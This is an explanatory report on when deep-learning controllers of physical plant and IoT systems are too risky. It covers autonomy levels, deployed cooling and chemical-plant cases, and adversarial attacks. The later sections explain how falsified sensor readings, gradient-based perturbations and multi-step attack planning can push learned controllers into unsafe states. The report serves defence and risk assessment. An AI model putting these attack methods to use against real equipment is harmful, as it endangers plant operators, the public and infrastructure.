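# Deep learning in charge of safety-critical IoT systems: when is it too risky without robustness guarantees?

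## What does it mean to let deep learning run an IoT system?

Deep learning is a way of making software from examples. Engineers choose the general structure of a neural network, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers, and a training program adjusts the numbers until the formula's outputs fit the examples. An Internet of Things (IoT) system consists of networked devices that measure the physical world or act on it. Deep learning runs such a system when the network's outputs control the devices, for example by setting how far a valve opens, how fast a fan turns, or how much power a battery releases. A wrong output can then ruin equipment or injure someone, and an attacker may be able to cause such an output by tampering with the network's inputs.

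### The control loop

Many definitions of the IoT are in use. *IoT Definitions* (2023), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an IoT device as one with at least one sensor or actuator and at least one network interface, such as Ethernet or Wi-Fi. A 2020 US law uses the same definition. A sensor turns a physical property into a number, and an actuator, such as a valve, breaker, switch or motor, turns a command into a physical change. People who run factories and utilities more often use the term operational technology (OT), which means the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. IoT and OT overlap heavily, but a pump controller with no network connection is OT and not IoT.

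These parts work together in a control loop, as NIST described in its September 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor sends a measurement to a controller. The controller compares the measurement with a set point, which is the value the operators want, and calculates a command for the actuator to carry out. This changes the physical process and therefore the next measurement, and the cycle repeats after anywhere from a few milliseconds to a few minutes. Loops can also be nested, with an outer loop choosing the set point for an inner one. A learned controller is a neural network that takes the controller's place and sets either an actuator or a set point. Its errors have further effects that a wrong label on a photograph would not, because each wrong action changes the network's next input.

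A person can also act on the sensor data. In NIST's example, a sensor detects high temperatures in a server room and control-centre staff switch on an extra air conditioner.

### The same loop inside a computer system

The servers in that room are computer systems that need looking after too. AIOps is the use of AI to detect, diagnose and repair faults in such systems. The research firm Gartner introduced the term in 2016, according to *A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025). AIOps relies on telemetry, the data a system produces about its own operation. The survey sorts the traditional kinds into metrics (numbers such as processor load or network delay), logs (written records of events) and traces (the path of one request through the many services that handle it). Telemetry takes the place of thermometer readings, and commands that restart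 a program, add capacity or change a setting take the place of valves and motors. Each command affects the system and so changes the telemetry that follows.

For a long time these systems rarely acted on their own outputs. Zhang and colleagues found that, before large language models, work on automatic repair had mostly stopped at sorting incidents or recommending a solution, and that each model needed retraining when the software around it changed. Language models can read free text such as logs with little preparation, write scripts and call other programs. An operations agent is a program built on a language model that reads telemetry and can change the systems it monitors. It can therefore detect a fault, diagnose it and carry out the repair.

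### A network that cools a server room

A small example makes the mechanics visible. A server room produces 8 kW of heat. For each kilowatt that the cooling plant fails to remove, the temperature rises by 0.1 °C a minute, and it falls at the same rate for each kilowatt removed in excess. Heat damages the equipment at 32 °C. The plant can remove at most 12 kW. A neural network reads the thermometer and sets the cooling power u, in kilowatts, to

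u = 6 + 2·ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1),

where x is the measured temperature minus 25. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0.

The formula has the structure that *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of provable robustness, gives for ReLU networks in general. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies ReLU, except the last layer, which skips the ReLU. Here the single hidden layer computes x + 1 and x − 1 and sets any negative result to zero. The output layer then adds the two results with weights 2 and −1, plus the constant 6. Deep networks stack many such layers, but the graph is always made of straight pieces. Here it bends at 24 °C and 26 °C.

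| Measured temperature | x | Network output u | Cooling delivered | Change in temperature per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | −5 | 6 kW | 6 kW | +0.2 °C |
| 24 °C | −1 | 6 kW | 6 kW | +0.2 °C |
| 25 °C | 0 | 8 kW | 8 kW | 0 |
| 26 °C | 1 | 10 kW | 10 kW | −0.2 °C |
| 28 °C | 3 | 12 kW | 12 kW | −0.4 °C |
| 30 °C | 5 | 14 kW | 12 kW | −0.4 °C |

The temperature stays constant only at 25 °C, where cooling equals the 8 kW of heat. Between 24 and 26 °C the formula reduces to u = 8 + 2x, so the temperature changes by 0.1 × (8 − u) = −0.2x degrees a minute. If the network recalculates once a minute, each step removes a fifth of the remaining gap from 25 °C, so a gap of 1 °C shrinks to 0.8 °C, then 0.64 °C, and continues towards zero. Below 24 °C the room warms by 0.2 °C a minute until it enters that band, and above 26 °C it cools at least that fast. A room that starts at 30 °C is below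 26 °C after 12 minutes and within 0.1 °C of 25 °C after 22.

So the room settles at 25 °C from any starting temperature. This is a very simple example of a closed-loop guarantee, a proof of how a controller and the plant it controls behave together over time. It assumes that the thermometer reads correctly and that the servers keep producing 8 kW.

### Why there is no rule to inspect

The cooling network contains only seven numbers, so its behaviour can be worked out by hand. Networks in practical use contain thousands or billions of numbers, and engineers don't choose them individually. In the most common kind of training, a program measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers in a set of examples and adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference. In reinforcement learning, the program tries out actions and adjusts the numbers to favour those that earned higher scores.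 Neither process produces an explicit rule such as "above 28 °C, run at full power".

A conventional industrial controller does contain such lines, because an engineer wrote them, and another engineer can read them and object. With a neural network, the second engineer can print every weight and calculate the output for any one input, but has no short statement of how the network behaves across all inputs. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies describe deep learning systems as often opaque and hard to audit. The agencies leave open whether existing tools for explaining such models would be adequate for OT.

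### Four degrees of autonomy

How much this opacity matters depends on what stands between the output and the actuator. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, are the source of a scale of ten levels that engineers still cite. Four degrees are enough here:

- **Advice only.** The network displays a cooling level, and an operator decides what to set.
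- **Action after approval.** The command is ready, and the system sends it once the operator agrees.
- **Action with a right of veto.** The command goes out after a fixed delay unless the operator stops it.
- **Action alone.** The command goes out at once. The operator hears of it afterwards, or never.

On the ten-level scale reprinted in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020), the system gives advice at levels 2 to 4, acts only with a person's approval at level 5, acts unless a person vetoes it at level 6, and acts alone from level 7 up. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, uses the more familiar labels "in the loop", for a human who has to confirm decisions, and "on the loop", for a human who supervises a system that normally acts without help. Autonomous operation means that decisions take effect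 without a person approving each one, so it covers level 6 and above.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has independently of its ability, since a very capable agent may still have to ask before every step. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on the range of actions open to the agent. The cooling network has full autonomy but hardly any agency, because it sets only one number. An operations agent that can run any administrative command, but only after a person clicks to approve it, has a lot of agency and hardly any autonomy.

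Microsoft sells the Azure SRE Agent, which repairs systems in its cloud. Microsoft says one setting is for agents that only monitor. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change to the infrastructure and a person approves or denies it, while in Autonomous mode the agent makes the change and reports it. Microsoft recommends Review mode for incidents in production systems, but new incident response plans default to Autonomous. Even in Review mode, the agent needs approval only for infrastructure operations and can send emails without it. A single product can therefore have different degrees of autonomy for different types of action at the same time.

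Human approval is also too slow for some control loops. If the cooling stopped, the server room would warm by 0.8 °C a minute and go from 25 to 32 °C in under nine minutes. An operator who had to approve a new cooling level every minute would face 1,440 requests a day and would soon stop reading them. NIST says that human oversight is essential in most safety-critical operations, but that people may be unable to meet the timing some processes require. Shneiderman thinks part of the problem is the automation scale itself, which he calls "mind-limiting" because it implies that more automation always means less human control. His criticism seems right for the server room, where an operator could choose the target temperature and the permitted range of cooling, and let the network act alone within those limits. But he accepts that devices such as airbags and pacemakers leave no time for intervention,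 and says they need extremely careful design and extensive testing.

### Where the degrees fall on an industrial site

Engineers commonly describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which groups its equipment and networks into levels, from the machinery up to office systems. CISA and ASD's ACSC list typical uses of AI at each level. The agencies do not rate how autonomous each use is, so the last column below is an inference from what each use involves.

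| Purdue level | What sits there | Uses of AI that the agencies list | Degree of autonomy implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations | None, as no model decides anything here |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | Light predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state | Action alone, for balancing loads and maintaining the safe state |
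| 2: local supervisory | Operators' screens and the systems behind them | Early signs of equipment faults, with an alert to the operator | Advice only |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Production management and stores of past measurements | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations | Advice only |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Ordinary business computing | Agents and language models for workflow; threat detection; autonomous cyber defence | Anything from advice to action alone |

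In the agencies' examples, AI acts autonomously at Level 1 and at Levels 4 and 5, and gives advice at the levels in between. The Level 1 models are small and make narrow, quick decisions. The agents at Levels 4 and 5 have a wide reach, though the agencies note that language models there may be working on data exported from the plant. The cooling network would belong to Level 1 if it commanded the cooling plant directly, and to Level 2 if it sent set points to the plant's existing controller. If nobody approved those set points, the network would have more autonomy than anything the agencies list for Level 2. Elsewhere, the agencies ask operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

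### Error, drift and attack

A learned controller can fail by accident. The training data may have had too few examples from some ordinary region of inputs, or a thermometer may break. It can also fail through drift, when conditions move away from those in the training data. Suppose someone installs more servers and the heat rises from 8 to 10 kW. The formula is the same, but cooling now matches heat at x = 1, and the room settles at 26 °C. Above 12 kW, no output could hold the temperature, because the cooling plant cannot remove heat any faster.

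An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong or harmful output. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning separates poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data or the model, from evasion, in which the attacker alters the input to a finished model. Attackers' knowledge ranges from full access to the model to only being able to send it queries and see its answers. A threat model states what an attacker knows, can change and wants. In the server room example, the attacker might know the formula, be able to shift the thermometer reading by a few degrees, and want the room to reach 32 °C.

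A good record in service is weak evidence about attacks, because an attacker who has found a bad input can send it immediately, even if chance might produce it only once in a thousand years. Microsoft suggests watching its agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switching the cases that staff consistently approve to Autonomous. This is a reasonable way to learn how the agent performs on ordinary days, but it doesn't show how the agent handles altered telemetry if nobody altered any in those weeks.

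Developers can go further and attack their own model. If it withstands every attack they try, it has empirical robustness, but attacks they did not try may still succeed. Li and colleagues observe that more sophisticated attackers can often break such defences, and NIST finds that many available defences were adopted because they seemed to work in practice. A robustness certificate is a proof that a network's output keeps a stated property for every input in a stated set. Someone who tests the cooling network from 24 to 26 °C in steps of 0.1 °C sees 21 outputs, all between 6 and 10 kW. A certificate would prove that the output stays within those limits for every reading in that range, including untested ones such as 25.0371 °C. The proof is short in this case because the output is 8 + 2x and x lies between −1 and 1. The certificate would not cover a reading of 27 °C, which is outside the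 range.

For larger networks, engineers use a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property or find an input that breaks it. When the usual deterministic verifier returns "true", the property holds for every input in the set. When what Li and colleagues call a complete verifier returns "false", an input that breaks the property exists. An incomplete verifier runs faster because it uses rough bounds, but it may also return "false" because those bounds were too loose. The engineer then cannot tell whether the weakness lies in the network or in the method.

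## Where does deep learning already act on physical plant, and what keeps it within bounds?

Most of the well-documented cases concern cooling. Cooling uses a great deal of electricity, its equipment already has sensors and networked controls, and a wrong setting usually does no damage for minutes. Systems trained by reinforcement learning also run parts of a few chemical and gas plants. Developers have mostly kept conventional controls underneath these systems, but they have published almost nothing about what happens when someone alters the sensor readings.

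### From advice to action at Google

In 2016 Google and its AI subsidiary, DeepMind, built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres. Operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves, which they found too much work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced a new system that was sending its settings straight to the equipment. Every five minutes it collects readings from thousands of sensors, and deep neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system then sends the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that satisfy its safety limits.

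Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. For example, the AI discards settings when its predictions are too uncertain, and the data centre's local control system checks every instruction against its own limits. If the AI breaks a limit anyway, control passes automatically to a neutral state. Operators can return to the conventional rules at any time. Google also confined the AI to a narrow operating range at first and accepted smaller savings.

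*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, because Google's system may be a form of predictive control. The distinction matters little here, since a neural network's predictions determine what the equipment does in either case.

### Inside the controller of two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later project by DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, with much more detail about how the system worked. The system controlled chillers, the machines that cool water for air conditioning, at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. It could change 12 settings, such as the number of pumps running and the temperature of the chilled water. It ran for three months at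 each site, on alternate days.

Every five minutes the software generates about 100,000 combinations of settings. Ten neural networks each predict the energy use and 24 other quantities over the next 15 minutes. A combination passes only if μ + σ stays within the limit for each quantity that has an upper limit, where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. For example, if the supply water may not exceed 45 °F and the predictions average 44 °F, the combination passes with a σ of 0.5 °F but fails with a σ of 1.5 °F. Including σ makes the test stricter where the system has little data, but it gives no protection when all ten networks make the same wrong prediction. Among the combinations that pass, the system usually picks the one with the best energy score. About 5% of the time it tries a promising but uncertain one in order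 to learn.

Luo and colleagues had to satisfy 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the resulting measurements. Software can guarantee that a setting stays within its limits by blocking any value outside the range. Measurements also depend on how the building responds, and Luo and colleagues found that they could not guarantee those limits. Trane's conventional rules sometimes broke the measurement limits too. The same difference exists in the server room from the previous section. The network there always sets cooling to at least 6 kW, so it always satisfies a rule requiring that minimum. But if it stayed at 6 kW while the servers produced 8 kW of heat, the room would go from 25 to 32 °C in 35 minutes.

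A Trane operator had to flip a switch before the system's settings could take effect in the building. Control returned to the conventional rules if the system broke a limit by too much or found no permitted combination of settings.

Sensors drifted during the experiment. In one case, the thermometer inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the 45 °F limit applied. The system learned to set the chiller to 47 °F so that the main thermometer would read 45 °F. This worked because the main thermometer was accurate. Luo and colleagues did not test what the system would do if an attacker shifted that thermometer's readings.

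### Data centres from 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, a neural network has set the target for airflow into one of Meta's data-centre regions, and the supply fans change speed to meet it, according to *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (Meta, 2024). Meta trained the network in a simulator based on the physics of the buildings. Meta (2022) had warned that a single miscalculation during an experiment on a live data centre could cause a loss of power. A simulator can also produce conditions that have not yet occurred at the real site. Meta reports that temperatures stayed within specification, and in 2024 it was extending the method to its other existing data centres.

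Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, thought simulators differed too much from real server rooms, so they trained their network only on records from a commercial data centre in China. The records covered 20 months in one room and 15 in another. The network directly set the fan speed and valve opening of each cooling unit, a total of 22 settings in the room with 11 units. The data centre's operator let it control four units at first, then six, then all of them. Conventional controllers ran the units it did not yet control.

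The network ran for over 2,000 hours in 2024, and Zhan and colleagues observed no breach of the temperature limit. However, their main comparison with the network controlling every unit lasted only 24 hours in one room and about 55 in the other. When they tried other learning methods on a small test rig with 22 servers, two of the methods let the supply air get too warm. One network's good record therefore does not show that learned control in general will stay within temperature limits. The choice of safeguard also matters. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes research in which imitating existing control first, and then correcting each command before use, led to far fewer temperature breaches than penalising breaches during training.

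Newer systems can act much faster. Phaidra, a company that Jim Gao co-founded and now runs, sells a system that sets targets for the liquid cooling of AI chips. Coolant warms slowly, so a conventional controller that waits for its temperature to change reacts three to five minutes late. Phaidra's system instead monitors the power that the server racks draw and responds in under ten seconds, according to Phaidra (2026). No operator could approve changes at that speed. Phaidra and the cloud company CoreWeave are now extending the system across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled machines. NTT Data and Daikin are at an earlier stage and planned to start a trial of predictive cooling control in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*.

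### Chemical and gas plants

In early 2022 the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR let a reinforcement-learning system run a distillation column in Japan for 35 days. The column separates two substances with similar boiling points, and rain or snow can disrupt it. The system set the valves, which experienced staff had been doing by hand because conventional controllers could not handle these conditions.

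Yokogawa (2022) describes the precautions. The companies trained the system in a simulator, then compared its choices with past and live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied. They kept the plant's interlocks, which block unsafe operations, and its emergency shutdown equipment, and planned what staff would do if the AI malfunctioned. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, was formally adopting the system. By then the system had run for almost a year, apart from a maintenance shutdown, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. The same control model still worked after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown.

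Yokogawa (2025) reported in October that several such systems were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The process uses a liquid called amine to remove hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Hydrogen sulphide is poisonous, so a serious failure could injure people as well as damage equipment. Yokogawa introduced the systems in three phases and again relied on the plant's existing safety functions.

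The Yokogawa cases may not involve deep learning. The company calls its method Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming and does not mention neural networks in its announcements. Kernel methods are another way of fitting a formula to data. The cases are still relevant because the control rule comes from training rather than from an engineer.

### What the savings are worth

Nearly all the reported benefits come from the companies that built or sold the systems, or from researchers working with them.

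| Case | Reported benefit | Compared with | Whose figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data centres | About 30% less power per unit of cooling after nine months, up from 12% at launch | Performance before AI control | Gamble and Gao, for the developer |
| Two commercial buildings | 9% and 13% less energy | Trane's conventional rules, on alternate days | Luo and colleagues, developers and vendor |
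| Meta's pilot region | 20% less fan energy, 4% less water | Earlier operation | Meta, developer and operator |
| Chinese data centre | 14–21% less cooling-unit energy for the same server energy | Conventional controllers under similar loads | Zhan and colleagues, developers |
| Distillation column | 40% less steam and CO₂ | Manual control | Yokogawa, vendor, with the operator |
| Fadhili gas plant | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | No stated baseline; initial results | Yokogawa, vendor |
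| Liquid cooling of AI chips | Temperature overshoots 75–80% smaller | Well-tuned conventional controllers | Phaidra, vendor |

Luo and colleagues made the most careful comparison. They discarded the first two hours after each change of controller and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, so savings at a typical plant might be larger. The system saved less on hot days with high demand, when the chillers ran near their maximum.

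A large percentage saving can also be a modest amount of energy. In one of the Chinese server rooms, the cooling units used about 4.4% as much energy as the servers before the change and 3.4% afterwards. The 21% saving in cooling energy therefore equalled about 1% of the servers' energy use.

Some of these savings may be available without machine learning. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, compared two ways of running a heat pump in a house. Model predictive control, which calculates settings from an explicit model of the building, saved 18.1% of the energy used at a constant set point, and reinforcement learning saved 20.9%. The 95% confidence intervals (4.4 to 30.9% and 2.6 to 38.3%) overlap too much to tell which method saves more. They estimate that reinforcement learning would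 take about a third less engineering work in a new house, but they had difficulty starting it up safely. Zhan and colleagues' network did beat a predictive controller on their test rig, so how much a plant would lose by giving up learned control probably varies.

Autonomy also frees staff at the distillation column from setting valves by hand around the clock, which Yokogawa says has reduced stress and helped prevent human error. A fast controller can let a plant run closer to its limits. Phaidra says steadier temperatures let operators supply warmer water, which costs less to chill. But running closer to the limits reduces the safety margin. If the example server room normally ran at 28 °C instead of 25 °C, a complete loss of cooling would cause damage after five minutes instead of almost nine.

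### What a clean record can prove

Long operation without trouble is good evidence of ordinary reliability, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose that breaches of a limit happen at random and at a constant rate. After T hours without one, an engineer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/T per hour, because at that rate the chance of seeing no breach is e⁻³, or about 5%. After 2,000 hours, this upper bound is about one breach every 670 hours, or 13 a year. After a full year, it is about three a year. The true rates may be far lower, but the records are too short to show it. The calculation also assumes that future conditions resemble past ones.

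An attacker can create conditions that don't arise in normal operation. Zhan and colleagues' network reads about 80 values, and readings from neighbouring sensors in a server room tend to rise and fall together, so thousands of hours of normal operation cover only the combinations that the room itself produces. Someone who falsifies three sensors and leaves the rest alone can create a combination that never occurred in training or in service.

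The accounts in the table describe some mixture of limits on commands, operator override and conventional equipment underneath the controller. None reports testing the controller against deliberately altered readings or formally verifying it, though the companies may have done so privately. Researchers have known about this gap for years. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review by Wang and Hong, which found that only 11% of reinforcement-learning studies had reached a real building and named control security and robustness among the obstacles.

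*From Data to Valves* (2026) comes closest to filling this gap. It describes a deployed system for chilled-water valves in buildings, with a proven bound on how much any single corrupt reading can influence its forecasts. The bound holds whether a fault or an attacker corrupted the reading, which no operating record can establish. But it does not extend to the building's temperature. It also covers only single readings, and an attacker who controls a sensor can send another false one five minutes later.

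## How can false sensor readings make a learned controller do harm?

The simplest attack on a control loop is to falsify the sensor readings. If a thermometer reports that a hot room is cool, almost any controller will cool too little, whether it was hand-written or learned. Neural networks add two problems. Small changes to many inputs can combine into a large change in the output, even when no single reading looks wrong. An attacker who tampers with the training or a later update can also plant a harmful response that stays hidden until the network receives an input the attacker chose.

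### Many small errors in one direction

Researchers first noticed in image recognition that changes to an image too slight for a person to see can make a network misclassify it. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, trace this finding to work by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013 and Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014. Other researchers later fooled networks with stickers on traffic signs.

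Suppose a controller reads 100 thermometers and sets the cooling power by adding up the readings, each with a weight of either +0.2 or −0.2 kW per °C. An attacker lowers every reading with a positive weight by 0.1 °C and raises every reading with a negative weight by the same amount. Each shift removes 0.02 kW of cooling, so together they remove 2 kW. If the shifts had random directions instead, most would cancel out, and their typical total would be √100 × 0.02 = 0.2 kW. Random shifts would remove even 1 kW only about once in 3.5 million tries, so a test with random noise would almost certainly miss the problem.

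If a linear controller takes n readings with weights of size w, an attacker who shifts each reading by ε can move the output by n·w·ε. Random errors of the same size typically move it by √n·w·ε. The attacker's effect is therefore √n times larger, which is 10 times for 100 sensors and 100 times for 10,000. Real networks are not linear, but a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the same arithmetic applies to any change small enough to stay within one piece.

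Goodfellow's fast gradient sign method calculates which direction of change in each input would make the output worse, then shifts each input in that direction by the largest amount allowed. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) also describes a stronger method, projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller steps and recalculates the directions after each one. To use either method, an attacker needs the network's weights or a good imitation of the network. The attacker also needs to alter many readings at once, which is easiest at a point in the system that they all pass through.

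### A thermometer that reads low

The network that cools the example server room has only one thermometer, so small errors can't add up across sensors, but a false reading can still ruin the equipment. The network brings the measured temperature to 25 °C, so if the thermometer reads b degrees low, the room settles at 25 + b °C. The table shows what happens to a room that starts at 25 °C.

| Fault in the thermometer | Cooling | Result |
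|---|---|---|
| Reads 3 °C low | 6 kW at first, then rising to 8 kW | Room settles at 28 °C |
| Reads 8 °C low | 6 kW until the room reaches 32 °C | Damage after 35 minutes |
| Stuck at 24 °C or below | Always 6 kW | Damage after 35 minutes |
| Stuck at 25 °C | Always 8 kW | No change until the heat changes; at 10 kW of heat, damage after 35 minutes |

If an attacker fixes a thermometer's reading at 24 °C when the true temperature is 25 °C, the reading is off by only one degree at first, but by eight when damage begins. A reading fixed at 25 °C would be accurate at first. In either case, the attacker only has to wait for the servers to work harder, which makes the error grow.

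In every row, the network responds correctly to the reading it receives, and a conventional thermostat would fail in much the same way. *Trick or Heat?* (2019) describes tests on several real temperature-control systems in which researchers changed the sensor signals by interfering with the electronics that amplify them. The systems acted on the false temperatures and no temperature alarms went off. The researchers did not need to tamper with the control systems themselves.

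Each action by the controller changes the plant, and an attacker can adapt the next false reading to that change, which is not possible when attacking a single photograph. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, argues that small errors can grow as they pass around the control loop, and that decisions that are individually safe can together produce an unsafe result.

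But feedback can also work against an attacker. If one false reading reduces the server room's cooling by 2 kW for a minute, the room warms by 0.2 °C. The network starts to correct this at the next true reading, so the attacker must keep the error going for over half an hour to do damage. Operators have less time when a system reacts faster or cannot undo an action.

### Planning several steps ahead

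An attacker who can act repeatedly has to decide when to act and what to aim for. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) proposed two attacks. One alters the input only when a large effect is likely, rather than at every step as an earlier attack did. The other lures the system step by step into a state the attacker has chosen.

*Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) turns this choice into a general calculation. It describes the machine as a set of states, each with certain available actions, and each action leads to a next state. The main example is a simplified self-driving car whose states include keeping its lane, slowing down, passing, parking and standing still. The attacker wants the car to reach one of these states, such as standing still, as soon as possible.

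In each state, the attacker picks an action and tries to make the controller take it by feeding it false sensor data. The attempt succeeds with a known probability α that depends on the state and the action. If it fails, the controller does what it would have done anyway. These probabilities define a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model for making a series of choices under uncertainty. Existing algorithms can solve it to find an attack policy, which lists the best action to attempt in each state.

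An attacker's best first step can depend on how likely the next step is to succeed. Suppose a cooling plant can shut down from either a low-load mode or a maintenance mode. Each attempt to put the plant into low-load mode with false data succeeds with probability 0.9, but each attempt to cause a shutdown from there succeeds with probability 0.1. For maintenance mode, both probabilities are 0.5. If a failed shutdown returns the plant to normal, an attacker needs about 21 attempts on average through low-load mode, counting both steps, but only 6 through maintenance mode, even though low-load mode is easier to reach. Strengthening the part of the system that looks weakest may therefore achieve little if the attacker's best route doesn't pass through it.

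Choi and colleagues have not yet tested the framework, which they describe as work in progress, on a real system. It assumes that the attacker knows all the machine's states and every α, but a real attacker would have to estimate the probabilities, perhaps by watching the plant for a long time. The framework also leaves out failed attempts that cause some third action, which they say may happen in practice.

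### How much harm the attacks did in simulation

Changing a controller's decisions does not always do much damage. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) describes attacks on networks trained with recorded data from California homes to charge and discharge a battery in a simulated residential building. The attacker could read the network's weights and alter its inputs, which included temperatures, solar output and electricity prices.

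One attack tried only to make the network choose a different action, and it succeeded about 99% of the time. The building's electricity use barely changed, rising from 0.88 to 0.91 (where 1 is the use without a learned controller), because a slightly different charging rate makes little difference. When the attacker instead aimed for the worst action at every step, use rose to 3.27. But this attack changed the temperature readings by several degrees each time, and Broda-Milian and colleagues call it obvious.

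They then designed an attack between these extremes to make the battery charge when it should discharge, and the reverse. Against a network that could choose any charging rate, it reversed 96% of the decisions and raised electricity use to 1.24. Against the original network, which could choose only among 20 fixed rates, it reversed 26% and use reached 0.96. The choice of outputs can therefore affect how vulnerable a controller is. With smaller changes to the inputs, almost all the differences between successive readings stayed within the normal range, but the attack did less damage.

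Chung and Zhang attacked a learned controller for a simulated electricity network with 123 connection points and 20 solar installations. Each hour the controller adjusted batteries, inverters and other equipment to try to keep every voltage within 5% of its normal value. The attacker knew the controller's neural network and could falsify each voltage reading by up to 10% of the normal value. Over 50 simulated days, voltage violations rose from 650 without an attack to 3,000 with the fast gradient sign method and 5,437 with projected gradient descent.

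Projected gradient descent caused more violations than the simpler attack while making smaller changes to the readings. It pushed 44% of the readings to the 10% limit, compared with 92% for the simpler attack. Yet the controller's overall performance score fell further under the simpler attack. The score also counted power losses and wear from switching equipment, so an operator who watched only the score would have misjudged which attack was more dangerous. A 10% error is still large for a system whose safe range is 5% either way, and Chung and Zhang report no test of whether operators would notice it.

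Keeping the network's weights secret helps only partly. Broda-Milian and colleagues also trained a substitute network on records of the controller's inputs and actions, then used it to design false readings. These raised electricity use significantly, though the attack needed larger changes to the inputs. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports attacks on simulated cars and drones that required no knowledge of how the controllers worked inside. These controllers had been trained specifically to avoid unsafe behaviour. Under the strongest attacks, the average safety cost per run, a measure of how badly the system broke its safety limits, rose from 0.01 to 11.93 in one driving task and from 1.14 to 124.80 in another.

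### Where a learned controller does worse than a simple one

False readings can mislead both learned and conventional controllers, so the comparison between them matters most here. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) makes one such comparison, using a simulation of two wind turbines, one behind the other. The front turbine slows the wind for the one behind it, but it can turn slightly away from the wind to push its wake aside, which can raise the total power.

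Quick and colleagues trained a controller to do this while its sensors had random errors. They also trained a second network, an adversary, to set the errors. The adversary had access to the true conditions and could change the reported values of wind speed by up to 4 m/s, wind direction by up to 10°, and each turbine's power by up to 0.5 MW. It could change each error by at most a tenth of its limit every ten seconds.

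In the worst case, power fell 39% below what the turbines would have produced by facing the wind. In one simulation, the adversary made the rear turbine appear to produce no power. The controller then ordered the turbines to turn so far that, according to Quick and colleagues, real machines would probably have broken. Training with random errors had evidently not prepared the controller for deliberate ones. Training it against such an adversary worked much better, although Quick and colleagues warn that the results vary widely between training runs.

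A controller that calculated its settings from an explicit model of the wind lost most of its benefit under several of the attacks, but its power output did not fall far below that of turbines that simply faced the wind. Quick and colleagues built this protection into the experiment by letting the false readings affect the model's calculations but not its knowledge of which way the turbines faced relative to the wind. They did this because real turbines usually have limits that prevent extreme turning. The comparison therefore shows how much a fixed limit on actions can matter, not that conventional control is always safer. The errors were also large relative to the true wind speed, which was only 6 to 7 m/s.

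### Attacks on real equipment

Some of the best evidence from real equipment comes from SWaT, a six-stage water treatment testbed in Singapore. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) describes an attack there in which a falsified sensor reading made the water level in a tank look much higher than it was, and the actual level fell too low.

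*Learning-Guided Network Fuzzing for Testing Cyber-Physical System Defences* (2019) describes a program that learned which combinations of valve and pump settings would push SWaT outside its safe limits. Its attacks sent false commands to the equipment rather than false readings to a controller. One attack took about 15 to 20 seconds from the start of the program to the unsafe state. Two others got past a monitor that checked whether the readings were physically consistent.

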